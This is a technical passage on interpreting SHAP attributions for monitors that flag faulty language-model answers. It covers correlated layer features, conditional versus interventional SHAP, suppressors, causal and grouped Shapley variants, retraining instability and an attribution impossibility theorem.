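Much of the correlation comes from the residual stream. Each layer only adds to it, so a formula applied after layer 12 and again after layer 13 has mostly the same input. Suppose a feature is a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates, and layer 13 adds independent variation equal to a quarter of the feature's variance after layer 12. The feature's values at the two layers then have a correlation of $1/\sqrt{1.25}$, or about 0.89. Norms and logit-lens entropies are not weighted sums, but they are computed from the same overlapping hidden states.

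An attention head's weights at one position add up to one, so its attention to a retrieved document can rise only if its attention to something else falls. If the attention is split between two destinations, their shares have a correlation of −1. If it is split among four destinations whose shares have the same variance, and every pair has the same correlation, that correlation is −1/3.

Many statistics also vary with the target model's confidence. The entropy of the final prediction and of the later logit-lens predictions tends to be lower for familiar questions than for obscure ones. Two features can therefore be strongly correlated even if they come from different parts of the network and neither affects the other.

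### Three monitors with almost the same predictions

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the prediction entropies at layers 12 and 13, both standardised. Suppose their correlation is 0.99, so their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.14. One monitor outputs $x_1$ as its log-odds of a fault, another outputs $x_2$, and a third outputs their average. The three monitors will give most responses almost the same score and have nearly the same AUROC.

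The earlier rule for linear monitors, which multiplies each coefficient by its feature's difference from the mean, gives the interventional attributions even when features are correlated, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues note in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). The table shows these attributions for a response with $x_1 = 2.0$ and $x_2 = 1.9$, along with the conditional attributions, calculated assuming normally distributed features.

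| Monitor | Score | Interventional: layer 12 | Interventional: layer 13 | Conditional: layer 12 | Conditional: layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| $x_2$ | 1.90 | 0 | 1.90 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | 1.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.93 |

The interventional attributions describe each monitor correctly. But someone who had only the first monitor might report that signs of the fault appear at layer 12 and not at layer 13, and someone who had only the second might report the reverse, even though the data support neither conclusion.

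The monitor a researcher gets depends partly on the fitting method. Chen and colleagues point out that lasso regression, which forces many coefficients to zero, keeps only a few features from a correlated group, while a variant, the elastic net, spreads the weight across the group. The attention-head monitor of Ostmeier and colleagues also forces many coefficients to zero, so a head with no attribution may carry much the same information as one near the top of the ranking. Small changes in the training data can also affect which features are kept, which is one reason rankings may differ after retraining.

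### Inputs that no response could produce

Interventional SHAP mixes the response's value of $x_1$ with values of $x_2$ from other responses. If the response has a value of 2 at both layers and the background row has −1 at both, the monitor receives 2 for layer 12 and −1 for layer 13. That gap of 3 is more than twenty times the typical gap of 0.14, and real text is unlikely to produce it.

A linear monitor treats this combination like any other. A tree-based monitor could output almost anything, because its training data contained nothing similar. Suppose each entropy is simply high or low, the two layers always agree, and half of all responses are high at both. The monitor outputs 0.9 when both are high and 0.1 when both are low, so its average is 0.5 and a response that is high at both leaves 0.4 to explain. Let $a$ be the monitor's output when only layer 12 is high, and $b$ its output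 when only layer 13 is high. Neither case ever occurs. Interventional SHAP nevertheless gives

$$\phi_{12} = 0.2 + \frac{a-b}{4}, \qquad \phi_{13} = 0.2 - \frac{a-b}{4}$$

so the split depends entirely on what the monitor does with impossible inputs:

| Output if only layer 12 is high ($a$) | Output if only layer 13 is high ($b$) | Attribution to layer 12 | Attribution to layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
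| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.45 | −0.05 |

These four monitors agree on every response that can occur, and no test set drawn from real responses could tell them apart.

The problem is worse when features obey an exact formula. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a feature defined as the product of two others. Filling it in separately from those two almost always gives a value that isn't their product. Attention shares have the same problem because they must add up to 100%. If a 70% share for the document comes from one response and a 70% share for everything else comes from another, the monitor receives shares that add up to 140%. Kumar and colleagues also describe an attack by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate illegally on real cases but behave differently on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP generates,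 which makes the resulting explanations look fair.

### Credit for a feature the monitor never uses

Conditional SHAP largely avoids impossible inputs by filling in only likely values, but it can credit a feature the monitor ignores.

Take a monitor that outputs $x_1$ and nothing else. Both features follow a standard normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, and the response to explain has $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. The average output is 0. If $x_1$ arrives first, the expected output rises to 1 and $x_2$ adds nothing. If $x_2$ arrives first, it makes a high $x_1$ likely, so the expected output rises to 0.9 and $x_1$ adds only the last 0.1. Averaging the two orders gives

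$$\phi_1 = \frac{1 + 0.1}{2} = 0.55, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{0.9 + 0}{2} = 0.45$$

Interventional SHAP would give 1 and 0.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a simpler example, in which a binary feature has an exact copy that the model doesn't use, and the copy receives half of the credit. The effect also appears in real data. Chen and colleagues used a US health survey of 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years, with age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference as inputs. They left out body mass index, but conditional SHAP gave it credit and reduced the shares of the other features. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes a diabetes model that used only three of ten features, yet the other seven all received non-zero conditional attributions.

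A conditional attribution therefore can't establish that a monitor relies on a feature. With interventional attributions, a reader may wrongly take a zero to mean that a feature carries no relevant information. In the first row of the three-monitor table, layer 13 gets zero because the monitor doesn't use it, although it contains nearly all the information in layer 12. *Null importance* (2026) shows more generally that the meaning of a zero attribution depends on how the analyst defines the value of a set of features.

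TreeSHAP without a background dataset falls somewhere between the two versions. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) explains that TreeSHAP's branch counts reflect the conditional distribution only as the fitted trees represent it. Kumar and colleagues add that this method gives no credit to a feature that no tree uses, because the trees hold no information about it. Readers of a monitor paper need to know which setting produced the plot before they can interpret an attribution of zero.

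### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues argue that only the interventional version explains a model. They distinguish an object's real-world properties from the numbers an algorithm receives as input. The algorithm's output depends only on those numbers, so we should measure a number's influence by setting it by hand and letting the others vary as they usually do. Learning the value of $x_2$ changes what we expect $x_1$ to be, so conditional SHAP mixes the influence of one with that of the other. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP by the conditional version and used the interventional one as a convenient approximation, but Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version should be the definition.

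The main objection to interventional SHAP is that it evaluates the model on impossible inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland favored conditional SHAP for work such as risk management because interventional SHAP can produce implausibly large attributions for highly correlated features.

Sundararajan and Najmi think the disagreement undermines a common defence of SHAP. The uniqueness theorem assumes that $v(S)$, the monitor's output with only the features in $S$ known, is already defined, and each definition leads to a different "unique" answer. They propose filling in absent features from a single chosen baseline row, and prove that this is the only method that satisfies a longer list of axioms. It always gives zero attribution to features the monitor doesn't use. But a researcher has to justify the baseline, and a mixture of one response with one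 baseline row can be as unrealistic as any other mixture.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a "catch-22". Chen and colleagues reply that each version suits a different purpose, and they tested this with two experiments. In one, they trained a logistic regression to predict default from loan data, then replaced each applicant's highest-ranked features with their average values, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when they ranked the features by interventional SHAP, because the other version can rank unused features highly, and changing those does not affect the prediction.

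The other experiment used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. Chen and colleagues fitted a lasso regression, ranked the genes by each kind of SHAP and counted how many of the 40 appeared near the top. Conditional SHAP found more of them because the lasso had sometimes dropped a true gene and kept a correlated one, and conditional SHAP still assigned some credit to the dropped gene.

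Explaining why a monitor flagged a response is like the loan problem, so interventional SHAP is the better choice. Looking for the layers that carry signs of an error is more like the gene problem. Conditional SHAP may produce a better shortlist there because it spreads credit over everything correlated with the signal. For the same reason, it can show that a band of layers shares some information about errors but can't identify the layer where that information arose.

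*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) defends having both versions on similar grounds and notes that many other explanation methods require the same choice. This is a fair defence of SHAP, but it doesn't help a reader who isn't told which version a source used.

### A strong signal spread over many columns

Suppose ten adjacent layers carry almost the same signal, and a monitor gives each a coefficient of 0.1 and a separate feature a coefficient of 0.3. For a response in which every standardised feature equals 1, each layer has an attribution of 0.1 and the separate feature has an attribution of 0.3. The separate feature ranks first, although the ten layers together contribute 1.0, more than three times as much.

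Conditional SHAP gives the same ranking. The first layer added reveals the values of the other nine, so it gets the full 1.0. Each layer has a one in ten chance of being added first, so each averages 0.1. If a monitor has one column per layer for some statistics and a single column for others, the single columns therefore have an advantage in its bar chart. For example, Yang and colleagues' monitor has three entropies for every layer, so a statistic added only once, such as response length, would have this advantage.

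Duplicating one feature can reverse a ranking. In the earlier worked example, attention entropy received 0.20 and mid-layer prediction entropy 0.25 for a response in which both were high. If we add an exact copy of mid-layer entropy, Kumar and colleagues' formulas for conditional SHAP with a duplicated feature give attention entropy 0.217 and the two copies 0.117 each. Attention entropy moves from second to first, even though the copy adds no information and the monitor's output hasn't changed.

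Adding up the attributions of related columns helps, as long as the signed values are added before taking absolute values. For example, a monitor might measure the change between two layers by giving their values coefficients of +5 and −5. If the values are 2.0 and 1.9, the attributions are +10 and −9.5. Their sum is 0.5, which correctly reflects a small effect on the score, whereas their absolute values add up to 19.5. To rank groups of columns, a researcher should sum the signed attributions within each response, then take the absolute value of each sum and average over responses.

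### Suppressors: high rank without any signal

A feature can also rank high because it helps the monitor remove noise from another feature. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, and it may have no relation to the label. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) described this problem in brain decoding, where researchers train classifiers to identify mental states from electrode or brain-scan readings. They often treat the classifier's weights as a map of the brain regions involved.

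Suppose one electrode records the brain activity of interest plus the patient's heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second reading from the first, so both electrodes have weights of the same size. Someone who read the weights as a map would conclude that the brain activity occurs at both electrodes. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon relying on such a map could cut in the wrong place.

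The same thing could happen in a monitor. Imagine that the entropy of an answer, $x_1$, rises when the answer is wrong but also when the topic involves rare words. The entropy of the question, $x_2$, reflects only the rare words. Then

$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

where $s$ is +1 for faulty answers and −1 for good ones, in equal numbers, and $n$ is noise with a standard deviation of 2 that has nothing to do with faults. A monitor using only $x_1$ has an AUROC of 0.76, and one using only $x_2$ is at chance, 0.50. The monitor $x_1 - x_2$ cancels the noise and has an AUROC of 1.

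The interventional attributions in this last monitor are $x_1$ and $-x_2$. Their mean absolute values are 1.79 and 1.60, so a feature that carries no information about faults ranks just behind the one that carries all of it. Question entropy has the same distribution for faulty and good answers, but a summary plot would show low question entropy pushing the score towards "faulty". A reader could wrongly conclude that faulty answers tend to follow low-entropy questions. Conditional SHAP lowers the suppressor's share without removing it, giving mean absolute attributions of about 0.60 and 0.40.

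*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a more general version of this example. Permutation importance, LIME and both kinds of SHAP all assigned importance to the suppressor. Wilming and colleagues also warn that looking only at the top-ranked features does not exclude suppressors, because a suppressor's coefficient can be more than twice that of the informative feature.

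Haufe and colleagues' second example is nearly that extreme. One channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and the other has 0.04. The best combination of the two reaches 0.92 by giving the uninformative channel twice the weight of the other. SHAP is less misleading than the raw weights here because it multiplies each weight by the feature's distance from its mean, and the uninformative channel varies little. But that channel's mean absolute interventional attribution would still be about two-fifths of the other's.

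Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label, but not everyone has to accept that definition. The credit for $x_2$ accurately describes the monitor, whose AUROC would fall from 1 to 0.76 without $x_2$. It isn't evidence about how faulty and good answers differ, though. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) goes further and argues that a method that can't distinguish suppressors from other features can't be used to answer causal questions either.

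Two checks take little computation. The first is to compute each feature's AUROC on its own. A feature with a high attribution and an AUROC near 0.5 may be a suppressor, but it may also matter only in combination with another feature, or indicate a fault at both high and low values. The second, which Haufe and colleagues recommend for linear monitors, is to compute the covariance between each feature and the monitor's output. In the example above, this correctly gives 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

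*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found in simulations that suppressors can distort explanations from SHAP and several other methods. It says the extent of the problem in practice is hard to estimate and probably differs between fields.

### How much correlation does it take?

These examples use very strong correlations or carefully arranged noise, but much weaker correlations may also matter, as a simulation by Cickovic and Serafino of the Bank of England suggests. For *Explainability in machine learning*, a 2026 post on the staff blog Bank Underground, they generated datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise, so they knew the true ranking. The features were independent in one version and correlated in the other, where the median absolute correlation between two features was about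 0.20 and a few pairs were much more strongly related.

They trained a linear regression, a random forest, a boosted-tree model and a neural network on each version, then ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes with one feature. They repeated this 500 times and compared the rankings of the top ten features with the true order, using a rank correlation in which 1 means perfect agreement.

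Agreement was close to 1 for every method when features were independent. When they were correlated, median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and agreement was negative in some runs. In many runs, one of the three strongest features dropped far down the list or out of the top ten, while features with little or no effect moved up.

In their simulation, Cickovic and Serafino compared each ranking with the weights that generated the data, but a trained model may have learned different weights. Some of the disagreement could therefore come from the models and not from SHAP. Both sources of error matter to anyone using a SHAP plot to learn about the data. Monitors of language models are likely to be a harder case, since neighbouring layers can be far more strongly correlated than 0.20 and there may be hundreds of columns.

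### Misleading rankings without correlation

Removing correlation wouldn't make every SHAP ranking trustworthy. In *Explainability is Not a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang built a small decision tree whose three inputs are independent and uniformly distributed. It predicts how many extracurricular activities a student takes up. The tree predicts 1 for every honours student. Among other students, it predicts 7 for arts students from urban homes, 4 for arts students from non-urban homes and 0 for those not in arts.

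For an honours student from an urban home who studies science, honours status alone guarantees the prediction of 1, and the prediction can change only if honours status changes. Yet the exact Shapley value of honours status is 0, while field of study gets −0.50 and home gets +0.08. Learning that the student has honours lowers the expected prediction if nothing else is known, but raises it if the field is already known to be science. These effects cancel when averaged. If the predictions for the arts students were 2 and 3 instead, honours status would rank first, even though the prediction for honours students would still be 1.

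This example relies partly on treating class numbers as quantities. Monitors usually output a fault probability, so yes-or-no classifiers are a closer comparison. Marques-Silva and Huang checked all such classifiers with four yes-or-no inputs and found no case as severe as the one above, in which the only relevant feature gets zero and every irrelevant one gets credit. Milder problems were very common, and one occurred in more than 99% of the classifiers. Their standard is also demanding. They call a feature relevant if it helps to guarantee the prediction, whereas SHAP measures changes in an average, so the results can differ. Someone who reads a SHAP ranking as "what decided this prediction" is using relevance in their sense.

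Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, also trace misrankings to the averaging, and in their two-feature examples these mistakes became more common as the correlation rose. For example, a monitor that computes $0.5x_1 + x_2$ gives a score of 0.30 to a response with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -0.2$. If the features have a correlation of 0.6, the expected score is 1.10 given only $x_1$ and −0.26 given only $x_2$. The second estimate is closer to the actual score, so $x_2$ is more influential by Kwon and Zou's measure, but conditional SHAP gives $x_1$ the larger attribution (0.83 against −0.53). WeightedSHAP learns from data how much weight to give small and large sets of features, but its attributions don't necessarily add up to the monitor's score.

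### What the proposed repairs assume

Grouped Shapley values treat a set of related features as one player. SHAP either keeps the whole group or replaces it with values from a single background row, so combinations within the group stay realistic. This works well on several of the examples above. The ten diluted layers together receive 1.0 and rank above the feature worth 0.3. The four tree monitors whose attributions for layers 12 and 13 differed all give the pair 0.40. In the suppressor example, the pair gets credit for exactly the signal $s$.

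The researcher has to choose the groups, however, and the method works only if correlations between groups are weak. Grouping each statistic across layers lets a group keep a name such as "attention entropy", but ignores correlations between different statistics in the same layer. Grouping by layer accounts for those but ignores correlations between the same statistic's values in different layers. Grouping by measured correlation avoids both problems, but if a group mixes attention, norms and prediction entropy, its attribution doesn't support any claim about attention in particular. A suppressor in a different group from the feature it corrects will still get credit. Cickovic and Serafino recommend reporting results by group, but concede that defining meaningful groups can become "a research task in its own right".

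Conditional SHAP needs the distribution of the absent features given every possible set of present ones. Analysts have to estimate these distributions, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) is one recent attempt. Sundararajan and Najmi show that taking the distributions directly from the raw data fails badly for continuous features. If no other row shares any of the response's exact values, a single known feature identifies the response. The first feature added then gets all the credit, and because SHAP averages over every order of adding features, they all end up with the same attribution, whatever the monitor does.

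Assuming a normal distribution avoids this, but the features may not be normally distributed. TPA's numeral features, for example, have clusters of exact zeros, which a normal distribution doesn't produce. *Corr-SHAP* (El Hamdi, Charaabi and colleagues, 2026) uses a normal approximation to sample feature sets more efficiently, and reports more stable rankings on datasets with 8 to 15 features. It also cites close agreement with KernelSHAP as evidence of accuracy. But KernelSHAP treats the features as independent, so agreeing with it doesn't show that a method handles correlation correctly.

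The estimates also come with little guidance about their precision. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that two leading software packages offer no confidence intervals with established guarantees for the conditional importances they compute. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that conditional SHAP can reliably order two collinear features only if their effects differ, so better estimates can't break a tie between features with equal effects.

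Causal versions require the most knowledge because they need a graph of which features affect which others. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes setting the known features to their values and letting the features they affect respond. Suppose a monitor outputs only $x_2$, the entropy at layer 13, which has a correlation of 0.9 with the entropy at layer 12, and both entropies equal 1. If the correlation exists because layer 12 affects layer 13, layer 12 gets an attribution of 0.45 and layer 13 gets 0.55. If the correlation in the same data comes entirely from a shared cause, such as the difficulty of the question, the same monitor's attributions are 0 for layer 12 and 1 for layer 13.

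A related method, which Kumar and colleagues discuss, considers only orders that put causes before their effects. If layer 12 affects layer 13, this method would give layer 12 a credit of 0.9 in this example, even though the monitor never uses that layer. *cc-Shapley* (2026) uses the causal graph to give suppressors zero credit and pass their contribution to the features they correct. Its guarantee requires a faithful graph, which rules out causal effects that cancel exactly. *Causal SHAP* (2025) estimates the graph from the data with a causal discovery algorithm and gives zero credit to any feature that has no path to the outcome. If the algorithm misses the path from a feature that matters, that feature will also get zero.

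A transformer's architecture determines part of the causal graph, because layers run in order and later ones can't affect earlier ones at the same token. But the order of computation doesn't show how much of a correlation comes from a shared cause. A feature such as entropy also summarises thousands of numbers, so many different hidden states have the same entropy, and they can lead to different results in the next layer. "Set the entropy at layer 12 to 2" therefore doesn't describe one definite change to the target model, and its effect can't be predicted from a causal graph of such summaries.

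## Would retraining the monitor give the same ranking?

A SHAP plot explains one trained monitor. Retraining with another random seed, or on another few thousand responses, would produce a different monitor with nearly the same AUROC and possibly a different ranking. In clinical risk models, the rankings can differ greatly. In *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026), systolic and diastolic blood pressure are the two most important predictors for one member of an ensemble trained on the Framingham heart data, but they rank at the bottom for some other members.

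### Four sources of variation

Two runs of the same analysis can give different rankings for four reasons, and a researcher can isolate each by changing one thing at a time.

| Source | What to repeat | When it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | Retrain on the same rows with a new seed | When training leaves nothing to chance |
| Training sample | Retrain on a new draw of responses | Never, with finite data |
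| Background dataset | Explain the same monitor with new background rows | When the background is the full training set, or TreeSHAP uses none |
| Explainer's own sampling | Explain the same monitor on the same background again | With TreeSHAP, or with KernelSHAP run on every subset of features |

Retraining with a different seed doesn't always change the monitor. The seed controls the starting weights of a neural network and the rows and columns that XGBoost samples for each tree. *The Attribution Impossibility* describes a test with that sampling turned off, in which 50 XGBoost models trained with different seeds were identical. A regularised logistic regression also has a single best solution, which every seed should reach. Many monitors are logistic regressions, so finding that their rankings are stable across seeds is uninformative, and testing those rankings requires new data.

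The same work compares the effects of changing the seed and changing the training rows on the Breast Cancer Wisconsin dataset, which holds 30 measurements of cell nuclei for each of 569 tumours. The main measure, the flip rate, is how often retrained models rank two features in different orders. Zero means the order never changes, and about 50% means it is effectively random. Changing only the seed, with row sampling on, gave 67 of the 435 feature pairs a flip rate above 10%. Changing only the training rows gave 45 pairs a flip rate that high.

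To measure noise from the explanation step, the researchers trained one small neural network and ran KernelSHAP on it 20 times, each time with 50 new background rows. This made 47 pairs unstable, and using 200 rows instead reduced that to 18. Retraining the network made 380 pairs unstable, far more than the explanation step did.

Whether retraining the model or redrawing the background changes SHAP explanations more can depend on the dataset. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, used one seed for training and another for drawing 100 background rows, and varied them separately. On datasets of 392 and 988 rows, retraining generally caused more disagreement between explanations. On two datasets of about 45,000 rows, redrawing the background caused more. A plausible reason is that models trained on more data vary less between seeds, while the background sample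 stayed at 100 rows. The larger datasets had only eight and ten features, few enough for KernelSHAP to evaluate every subset of features, so the disagreement from redrawing must come from the background rows rather than from sampling subsets.

Hwang and colleagues also looked at explanations of single predictions, which are noisier than rankings averaged over many cases. In one example, a credit model rejected an applicant with high confidence, and two runs of the same explainer on the same model shared none of their top three features. Anyone using SHAP to explain why a monitor flagged one response should therefore run the explainer more than once.

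Some ways of reducing this noise change what SHAP measures. Replacing the background rows with a few cluster centres made the runs agree better, but Hwang and colleagues found that the attributions could differ sharply from those computed with the full training set. Agreement between runs shows only that the calculation is repeatable, so the researcher still has to check that it uses the intended background.

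### Why a steady AUROC doesn't guarantee steady attributions

Statisticians call the collection of nearly equally good models for a task the Rashomon set. Leo Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) defines it by choosing a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, finding the best one, $f^*$, and keeping every model whose loss $L$ is at most a fraction $\epsilon$ higher:

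$$\mathcal{R} = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le (1+\epsilon)\,L(f^*)\}$$

If the best monitor has a loss of 0.200 and $\epsilon$ is 5%, the set contains every monitor of the same type with a loss up to 0.210. The three monitors that read layer 12, layer 13 or their average would all belong to one such set, although their attributions had little in common. Membership depends on performance, so a steady AUROC over five training runs shows that all five monitors belong to the set, but not that their attributions agree.

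In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that make the same prediction also rely on the same features. They trained pools of 100 neural networks, varying only the starting weights, the order of the training data or the random dropping of units during training. They compared two networks' attributions only on inputs that both networks had put in the same class. Networks with similar accuracy still relied on different features. On tabular data, changing the starting weights generally produced the least overlap between the top features. The study used four attribution methods other than SHAP, so the problem isn't specific to Shapley values.

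Changing the starting weights often produced a smaller Rashomon set (the set of good models) than changing the data order did, yet the predictions of the networks in it differed more. Apicella and colleagues conclude that neither measure can replace the other and that researchers should analyse the size of the set and the differences in predictions together.

For small decision trees, a computer can list the near-best models in order. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) ranks features by how much worse the trees become without each one, and compares the ranking from the single best tree with the ranking from the best 10,000. On the "bank" dataset, the rank correlation was −0.22, so features that ranked higher in the best tree tended slightly to rank lower across the 10,000. Using the best 100 trees instead of one raised the correlation to 0.64. On a diabetes dataset, the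 single best tree reached 0.71, but the other trees were needed to find out that its ranking was more reliable there than on "bank".

### How boosted trees can widen a near-tie

Boosting may add to the problem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that it can turn a trivial difference between two correlated features into a large difference in SHAP importance. Suppose the prediction entropies at layers 12 and 13 are about equally good signs of a fault. The argument then runs as follows:

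1. The first tree has to split on one of them. Both reduce the error by nearly the same amount, so a handful of training rows decide the matter. Say layer 12 wins.
2. The second tree fits the residuals, meaning the errors that the first tree left. Splitting on layer 12 has already removed much of the signal the two layers share, so layer 13 has less to add, although no tree has used it yet.
3. Layer 12 has less to add as well, but it keeps a slight edge because the remaining errors reflect its own partial fit.
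4. Each later tree repeats the contest with the same tilt. Over hundreds of trees, layer 12 collects more of the splits and more of the SHAP credit.

Step 3 is the weak point. Caraker and colleagues support it with a two-step calculation in which the outcome is feature A plus noise, and feature B is only correlated with A. After one step, A's gain is $1/\rho^2$ times B's, or 1.23 at a correlation $\rho$ of 0.9. But A had the same advantage before that step because it is the real cause, so the calculation doesn't show that the advantage grows.

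If A and B contribute equally, linear boosting alternates between them instead of concentrating on one. Suppose the outcome is their average, their correlation is 0.9, and the learning rate is 0.1. Each feature starts with a covariance of 0.95 with the outcome. After the model fits A, the residual has a covariance of 0.855 with A and 0.865 with B, so the model fits B next. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the concentration in real boosted trees to threshold splits, to deep trees in which the first split affects the later ones, and to the random choice of columns for each tree.

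The better evidence comes from a simulation of five equally important features with correlations of 0.9. Adding trees to a single model steadily increased the top feature's share of the group's importance. Spreading the same number of trees over independently trained models and averaging the attributions kept that share flat.

In their main experiment, 50 features formed ten groups of five, and the outcome depended on the group averages. They repeated the analysis 50 times on fresh data and measured stability as the average rank correlation between the rankings. Their method, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), trains 200 XGBoost models with varied settings and discards the weak ones. It then selects up to 30 that use the features differently and averages their SHAP values.

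| What SHAP explains | Stability, $\rho = 0$ | Stability, $\rho = 0.9$ | Test error, $\rho = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tuned model | 0.972 | 0.958 | 0.613 |
| One model with about 15,000 trees | 0.955 | 0.938 | 0.733 |
| Average over 30 models with different seeds | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.576 |
| DASH | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.591 |

The 15,000-tree model has about as many trees as all the DASH models together, but each of its trees corrects the ones before it. The later trees therefore depend on arbitrary choices in the early ones, and adding more trees doesn't average those choices out. Averaging over separate models works because their arbitrary choices can differ, with one model relying more on layer 12 and another on layer 13.

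The table gives weaker support to Caraker and colleagues' further claim that a larger model makes the instability worse. The large model was already the least stable when the features were uncorrelated, and its stability gap with the tuned model grew only from 0.017 to 0.020 as correlation increased. It also predicted much worse, so overfitting may explain a good part of the gap. A more ordinary single model with 2,000 trees had a stability of 0.956, about the same as the tuned model, so using more trees didn't make the ranking more stable.

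These differences look small because the groups had very different effects, which kept most of the ranking in place. Stability can be much lower on real data. On the Breast Cancer dataset, where 21 pairs of features have correlations above 0.9, the stability of a single tuned model was 0.376, even though every run used the same data split. Averaging over seeds raised it to 0.862, and DASH raised it to 0.925. On California Housing, which has eight moderately correlated features, a single model's stability was already 0.969, and averaging made no significant difference.

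### The impossibility theorem

The same three researchers ask in *The Attribution Impossibility* whether any ranking could avoid the problem. They define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a monitor if it puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever that monitor gives $j$ the larger attribution.
- It is stable if it stays the same whichever retrained monitor the researcher happens to have.
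- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

The theorem assumes that reversals happen, meaning that for any two features in a correlated group, the first gets more credit in at least one monitor and the second gets more in at least one other. This assumption is called the Rashomon property. If it holds, no ranking can have all three properties.

The proof compares two features, the entropies at layers 12 and 13. A complete ranking has to put one of them higher, say layer 12. If the ranking is also stable, it puts layer 12 higher for every monitor. But some monitor gives layer 13 the larger attribution, and a ranking faithful to that monitor has to put layer 13 higher, which is a contradiction. Starting with layer 13 leads to the same contradiction.

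The proof doesn't depend on SHAP, trees or even correlation. The theorem defines stability so strictly that it nearly restates its assumption, since one fixed ranking can't match two monitors that disagree. In practice, the important question is how often real monitors rank two features in opposite orders.

According to the paper, reversals are unavoidable if two features play the same role in the data and the training procedure treats them alike. Every monitor that favours one feature then has an equally likely counterpart that favours the other, so either feature is equally likely to rank higher. Correlation alone isn't enough to cause frequent reversals. In the Breast Cancer data, the largest perimeter and largest area of the nuclei have a correlation of 0.98 and about equal importance, and their flip rate was 48%. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but differ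 in importance, and their flip rate was 2%.

It is harder to say how different two features must be for their order to stay the same when the monitor is retrained. At a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 between the features' effects, the flip rate is 48% in one of the paper's simulations and zero in another.

### Results that need extra axioms

The theorem itself needs only the assumption about reversals. The paper's best-known formula needs more. It says that in a boosted model, the feature chosen first gets more credit than its twin by a factor of

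$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

The reasoning is that once the first feature has accounted for everything the two share, only a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the twin's variance remains for later trees to use. The factor $1/(1-\rho^2)$ is about 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9 and about 50 at 0.99. The derivation assumes without proof that the trees divide their splits between the features in this proportion, and that a feature's SHAP importance is proportional to its number of splits. The result that averaging gives interchangeable features exactly equal credit also rests on assumptions of this kind.

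The proof assistant Lean has checked that these results follow from the axioms, but the paper's measurements suggest that XGBoost obeys the axioms only loosely. At a correlation of 0.9, the first feature had 1.3 to 2.5 times as many splits as the others, depending on tree depth. At 0.95, it had 1.3 to 2.6 times as many, while the formula predicts 10.3.

The paper gives a corrected factor, $1/(1-\alpha\rho^2)$, because one split captures only part of a feature's signal. For trees with a single split, it estimates $\alpha$ at about 0.6. The corrected factor is 1.9 at a correlation of 0.9 and 2.4 at 0.99, and never exceeds 2.5. A feature with twice its twin's credit can still look much more important in a bar chart, but the uncorrected factor of 50 shouldn't be quoted as a description of real monitors.

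### How common is the problem?

The researchers trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets and examined every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one such pair, three or more of the 20 models ranked the two features in the less common order. Fifty-two datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more. Monitors built on internal features usually fall in the second group, since the ones described so far have between 84 and 4,096 features.

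The paper calls 68% a conservative lower bound because a test with 20 models will often miss a pair whose true flip rate is only just above 10%. But the test can also fail a pair whose true rate is below 10%. A pair that only 5% of models would reverse still has a 7.5% chance of failing. If 30 such pairs are independent, the chance that at least one fails is about 90%. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) warns about this kind of multiple comparison. Part of the jump from 35% to 93% may reflect the larger number of pairs in wide datasets.

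The survey also gives a swap between two unimportant features the same weight as a swap at the top. It shows that complete rankings are rarely exactly reproducible when the data has many correlated features, but not that the top feature changes in 68% of datasets.

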